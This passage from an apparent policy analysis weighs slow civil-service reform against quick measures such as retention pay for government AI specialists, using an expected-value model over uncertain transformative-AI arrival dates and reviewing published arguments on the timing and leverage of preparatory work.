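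If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by July 2027, which would be very fast, most of its measures would start around January 2029. The chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then is 46 per cent on the table's average and 75 per cent in the AI Futures Project's column. If the House first voted on the act in July 2027 and the act then took nearly two years to become law, as the Chance to Compete Act did, most of its measures would start in late 2030.

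Eighteen months would be long enough to recruit and train a first group of evaluators if the money and hiring authority came with the law. If the money and authority came only when the duties began, the evaluators would start work unprepared, like the Permit Office's overloaded inspectors. Congress could avoid some of the delay if, before settling the regulator's powers, it paid an existing agency to build the team. The evaluators would be useful under any of the three bills, and if none passed, the government could use them to judge the companies' voluntary commitments.

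## Weighing a slow reform against an uncertain arrival date

A government could spend the next year hiring a few AI evaluators, or put the same money and effort into changing how its whole civil service hires. The evaluators would help soon, but the reform might eventually help far more if it takes effect before transformative AI arrives. To compare the two, a planner has to estimate how much each would help under every plausible arrival year.

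### The formula

For each possible year of arrival t, counted from the decision to act, the planner multiplies four numbers and then adds up the results:

value = sum over all t of p(t) × e(t) × s(t) × w(t)

- p(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives in year t.
- e(t) is the share of its full effect that the measure has reached by then.
- s(t) is the chance that the measure has survived until then.
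- w(t) is how important a capable government is if AI arrives in that year, with 1 as the normal level.

A reform would score 1 if it were complete from the first day, could never lapse and mattered equally in every year. Scores can only be compared between measures that cost the same.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a reform has no effect for two years, then improves steadily until it reaches its full effect in year 12. The alternative, such as a retention payment for the AI specialists a government already employs, works at once but never achieves more than 30 per cent of the reform's full effect. Transformative AI could arrive in year 2, 7 or 20. For now, neither measure can lapse, and capability matters equally whenever AI arrives, so s and w are both 1. These numbers are illustrative.

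| Arrival | Chance | Reform's effect by then | Adds to reform's value | Quick measure's effect | Adds to quick measure's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Year 7 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Year 20 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.35 | | 0.30 |

The reform is slightly better than the alternative, even though it is useless in half of the cases. More than half of its value comes from the case of AI arriving in year 20, which has a one-in-five chance. A reform can therefore be the better choice even when it is quite likely to come too late.

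The slow reform's lead is narrow, though, and it depends on the assumption that the quick measure achieves 30 per cent. The two would be level at 35 per cent, and nobody has measured how much a retention payment helps a government's work on AI.

### Reversal and the years after arrival

A modest risk of reversal changes the ranking. If each measure has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing every year, its chance of lasting t years is 0.95^t, or 90 per cent for year 2, 70 per cent for year 7 and 36 per cent for year 20. The reform's value then falls to 0.18 and the quick measure's to 0.22. The reform loses more because most of its benefits come late, when it has had more time to lapse.

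The ranking reverses at a yearly risk of about 2 per cent, which gives a measure roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. Past reforms fall on both sides of that rate. The merit rules of the Pendleton Act have lasted for more than a century, while many of the African schemes that Williams studied faded within a few years. The quick measure might also be more fragile than the reform, since a retention payment ends when somebody cuts its budget. If the quick measure's yearly risk were 10 per cent and the reform's stayed at 5, the reform would be slightly ahead, by 0.18 to 0.17.

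Counting the years after arrival helps the reform. The basic calculation looks only at how capable the government is at the moment AI arrives. If the important decisions fall evenly over the next five years, the planner should use the average effect over those years instead. For arrival in year 2, the reform rises from nothing to half of its full effect during that time, so the average is 0.25. For arrival in year 7 it is 0.75, and for year 20 it is 1:

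0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.55

The quick measure stays at 0.30. When the 5 per cent risk of reversal also applies, including during the five years, the reform scores 0.30 and the quick measure 0.19. So in this example, a planner's beliefs about the years after arrival matter more than a 5 per cent risk of reversal. A planner who thinks governments will make every important decision in the first few months should use the basic calculation, and one who expects a long series of decisions should use the average.

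### Changing the odds of early arrival

People disagree most about the 50 per cent chance of arrival in year 2. The next table varies that chance and divides the remaining probability between years 7 and 20 in the same proportion as before. Each cell gives the reform's value first, then the quick measure's.

| Chance of arrival in year 2 | Basic case | With 5% yearly reversal | Averaged over five years after arrival |
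| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.11, 0.24 | 0.43, 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.07, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| Measures tie at | 57% | 40% | 92% |

Two people who both put the chance at 50 per cent could therefore disagree about the reform in a way that more precise forecasts would not settle, because one worries about reversal and the other expects governments to be making important decisions for years.

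The next table scores the same reform against the three timelines set out earlier: the AI Futures Project's, Sentinel's and the slow case. It leaves out the possibility that the reform is reversed.

| Timeline | Reform's value at arrival | Averaged over five years after arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Sentinel | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Slow case | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Average of the three | 0.27 | 0.43 |

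The quick measure scores 0.30 in every row. On the average timeline, the reform scores lower than that if only the moment of arrival counts, and higher if the next five years count. The slow case supplies nearly four-fifths of the reform's 0.27 at arrival, although no forecaster has published that case. If a planner weights the two published forecasts equally, the reform matches the quick measure at arrival when the slow case has a weight of about 40 per cent. If the next five years count, a weight of about 6 per cent is enough.

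### Whether a slow reform is a hedge

People sometimes call slow reform a hedge against long timelines, meaning only that it would be useful if AI came late. Strictly, a hedge is an investment someone makes because it pays off when their other investments do not. A person who hedges accepts a lower average return in exchange for a smaller chance of ending up with nothing.

Suppose a funder has already paid for several quick measures and can afford one more project. Another quick measure would add 0.30 in expected value, and the reform would add 0.27. The reform is the better hedge because it does the most good if AI comes late, when the quick measures already funded will have done little. Choosing the reform would lower the expected value by 0.03.

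Homeowners sensibly make this kind of trade when they buy insurance, because losing the house would hurt them far more than paying the premium. But an impartial funder that cares only about how much good is done, and counts each unit of good equally whichever project produces it, should choose the quick measure. A mixed record of successes may be more comfortable for the funder's staff, but it doesn't benefit anyone else.

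When two measures could prevent the same disaster, their combined value depends on how much they overlap. If each works in half of all cases, having both prevents the disaster every time if those halves do not overlap, but the second adds nothing if they are the same half. An impartial funder should therefore pay for measures that work in different circumstances because they raise the expected good, not because it dislikes risk.

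### Dividing a budget

Diminishing returns give an impartial funder a better reason to fund both retention payments and the reform. The first payments might keep a ministry's five best AI specialists. Later payments would go to people who were less likely to leave or whose departure would matter less. At some point, another pound would do more good if spent on the reform.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of an extra unit of work might be proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done. Such a problem could need one unit of work, ten, a hundred or a thousand. Going from one unit to ten adds about as much to the chance of success as going from a hundred to a thousand, although the second step takes a hundred times as much work. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of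 the work done.

This gives a simple rule for dividing a budget. Let x(i) be the spending that would help if arrival case i occurred. An extra pound spent on that case is worth

p(i) × w(i) ÷ x(i)

The best division of the budget makes an extra pound do the same expected good in every case, because otherwise moving money to the case where it does more would be an improvement. This happens when each case's share of the budget is proportional to its probability times its importance.

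Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, quick measures help only in the early case and reform helps only in the late one. If capability matters equally in both, each gets half of the budget. If it matters twice as much in the early case, the products are 1.0 and 0.5, so quick measures get two-thirds and reform one-third. (In reality, quick measures would probably do some good in the late case too, which would shift the division.)

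The rule gives every case some money, however unlikely it is, because a logarithm implies that the first pound is enormously valuable. That doesn't fit a reform that achieves nothing below a certain scale. If a campaign to change a hiring statute needs £20 million and a funder gives it a third of a £30 million budget, that £10 million may buy nothing. The funder should either pay for the whole campaign, perhaps with partners, or give it nothing.

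### The early arguments about timing

The calculations so far set w at 1 for every arrival date, but small changes to it matter a good deal. If capability were a third more important in the year 2 case than in the others, the reform and the quick measure would tie at 0.35 in the basic example. People who work on AI risk have argued for more than a decade about which dates deserve extra weight, usually in terms of leverage, or how much difference a given effort would make if AI arrived at a given time.

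In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues that direct work on a risk is usually worth more when the risk is close, because people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade making one type of AI safer may later learn that a different type mattered. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

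He makes an exception for work that changes direction, builds lasting abilities or increases the resources available later. A student, for example, gets more use from a degree earned at the start of a career than at the end. Work that has to happen in sequence also needs an early start, as in building a skyscraper, where the tenth floor cannot go up before the ninth.

Civil-service reform fits these exceptions well. A ministry that recruits able people can use them on whichever AI problem turns out to matter, and reform usually has to go through its stages in order. But surveys at the time put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. Spending ten years building an ability makes sense over that period, but not if human-level AI is only five years away.

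In a postscript, Ord accepts an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing more direct work early. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each extra hour adds more to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt compares the value of work aimed at early arrival, v(S), with work aimed at later arrival, v(L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well present work is likely to fit the problem, and r is the total relevant effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about how early and late arrival compare on each factor. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on early arrival therefore seemed about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, although they thought early arrival much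 less likely.

A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, gave the opposite answer. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of the work people had already done on each problem. The median guess for that ratio was 3, so the result was 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. This made work on later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on earlier arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

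The odds have changed a great deal since then. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" meant before about 2035. If arrival by then is now at least as likely as arrival later, p(S)/p(L) is at least 1, and the other medians give ratios of 15 in one model and 3 in the other. These ratios are rough because the medians were guesses about a different period, but both models now favour early arrival. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the Center on Long-Term Risk also concluded that funders should probably spend more now.

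### The leverage debate in 2026

MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, challenge the idea that early arrival always deserves extra weight. They wrote the note for Forethought, which researches how to prepare for very advanced AI. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is.

They accept that if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over will be higher. But a longer wait gives people time to gather money, train researchers and understand what they are doing. It also changes the value of success. Preventing a takeover does more good if the world that survives is a good one, so they multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future that follows.

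MacAskill and Taylor's own estimates of that value were 29 and 54 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2027. On the higher estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should concentrate on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in these numbers, and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the order.

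They conclude that the best choice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train people or build organisations. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

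Civil-service reform would serve both purposes, and it could use a lot of money over a long period. On this view, a funder has more reason to support it than an AI specialist has to spend the next three years on it.

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, Todd suggests aiming a little later than the earliest scenario for AI's arrival, at the point where a person's growing ability and falling leverage balance. He describes the case for acting as if AI will come soon, since the world will be least prepared then and people can change their plans if it does not. But a new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much.

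The same reasoning applies to the illustrative reform, which gains a tenth of its full effect each year after year 2. Effect times leverage peaks between years 6 and 7 if leverage falls by 20 per cent a year, and between years 11 and 12 if leverage falls by 10 per cent. If leverage falls quickly, a slow reform is therefore most useful for medium arrival dates, and its large effect in year 20 is worth much less than it seems.

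Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, not when AI will reach some level of ability. He takes estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how those decisions are distributed over time, then multiplies them by a leverage factor of three for the years before 2029, one for 2029 to 2036, and one-third for later years.

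| Period | Share of decision importance | Share after adjusting for leverage | Illustrative reform's average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 0.2 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 0.6 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | about 1 |

Levin applies this to someone choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. Without the degree, they would work during periods that account for 60 per cent of decision importance. With it, they would miss the first 15 per cent but be 1.4 times as effective during the other 45, which is worth 63, so the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment for leverage, starting work now is better, at 87 compared with about 60 for the degree.

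Like the degree, the reform produces nothing at first and more later. If it starts in January 2027, its value is 0.57 using the unadjusted shares, nearly twice the quick measure's 0.30. With leverage included, its value is 0.29, about equal to the quick measure's.

The adjustment for leverage determines the result, but there is very little evidence for its size. Levin took the multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says they could be totally wrong. He wrote in June, before several forecasters brought their AI arrival dates forward in November. Shifting weight from later decisions to earlier ones would lower the reform's estimated value further.

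Governments also have a reason to adjust less than Levin does. Part of the case for giving early arrival extra weight is neglectedness, meaning that one more researcher or donor matters more when few others are working on the problem. This is relevant to an outside funder, who adds to other people's work. The number of other people working on AI risk matters much less to a cabinet deciding how to run its own civil service, because that choice affects how well it makes decisions that nobody else will make for it. The cabinet should still give early arrival extra weight if mistakes in those decisions would be more dangerous in that case.

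### What a government can leave until later

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider how much people could leave to an aligned superintelligence. For example, they see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it much faster.

But they would not leave everything. Some problems will arrive before an AI that can solve them, and some opportunities will close. New institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. If people stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to learn fast enough once AI progress accelerates. Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists improving slow-moving institutions among the solutions that are feasible only if work starts beforehand.

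The long payoff lag of civil-service reform is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that there is enough time. If a reform needs ten years and AI progress accelerates in three, the reform may be impossible to do later, and even starting now may be too late.

Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend for governments is much quicker than reforming the whole civil service. They suggest higher salaries for experts in AI policy, computer hardware and information security, and secure access to the best AI models for officials who do sensitive work. They also want agencies to change hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants for lacking formal qualifications. They point out that a lot of preparation wastes little money or effort if it turns out to be unnecessary. That is true of a secure AI system for one ministry, but less true of a reform that occupies thousands of officials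 for a decade.

A government could also take quick measures now and start the slow reform in year 2 if transformative AI has not arrived by then. In the basic example, the delay lowers the reform's value from 0.35 to 0.29, because the reform would reach only 0.3 of its full effect by year 7 instead of 0.5. In return, the government has an even chance of never paying for the reform. The saving would be less than half the reform's cost, since a government that started now would have spent only part of the money by year 2.

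Waiting is politically risky, however, because a government that has the votes for a reform today may not have them in two years. A sensible compromise may be to take the cheap early steps now, such as drafting the law and testing new examinations in one agency, and put off the expensive ones.

### Other benefits, other funders and early gains

Supporters of reform could object that these calculations leave out most of what a civil service does. A reformed civil service would also be better at delivering post, collecting tax and running hospitals, whether or not AI arrives, and a government should count those benefits. In the version with a 5 per cent risk of reversal, the reform trails the quick measure by only 0.04, so it would come out ahead if its ordinary benefits exceeded the quick measure's by more than 0.04 on the same scale.

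But those benefits also come late, and automation could remove some of them. A funder with money set aside for AI risk has less reason to count them, because if better tax collection justifies a reform, the finance ministry has good reason to pay for it.

A related worry is that others are already funding reform. If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra money depends on the percentage it adds to existing spending. Suppose a government spends £100 million on general reform and £5 million on keeping its AI specialists. Another £1 million raises the first total by 1 per cent and the second by 20 per cent, so general reform would be the better use of the money only if its probability multiplied by its importance were more than twenty times as high.

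The planner should count only spending that serves the purpose, as Cotton-Barratt does. A large programme may do nothing to help a ministry assess AI systems. The relevant spending could then be close to zero, and a small grant to add AI posts to the programme might be unusually valuable.

The funder also has to ask what would happen without its money. If the government would have started the same reform a year later anyway, the funding only makes it start a year sooner. In the basic example, a one-year delay lowers the reform's value from 0.35 to 0.32, so the funder's contribution is 0.03, a tenth of the quick measure's value.

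The last objection is that the reform should not score zero in year 2, because some reforms improve the work of existing staff well before they are complete. Suppose protection from political dismissal gives the illustrative reform 20 per cent of its full effect by year 2. Its value in the basic case rises from 0.35 to 0.45. With a 5 per cent risk of reversal, it rises from 0.18 to 0.27, which puts it ahead of the quick measure again, and 10 per cent of the full effect by year 2 would be enough to match the quick measure.

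But the early gain counts toward the reform only if it helps with work on AI and the government can't get it separately. A ministry may be able to protect its AI specialists without changing every pay scale and entrance examination. It should then compare that protection with other quick measures and judge the rest of the reform on what it adds. In this example, the rest is worth at most 0.35, all of which depends on AI arriving after year 2.
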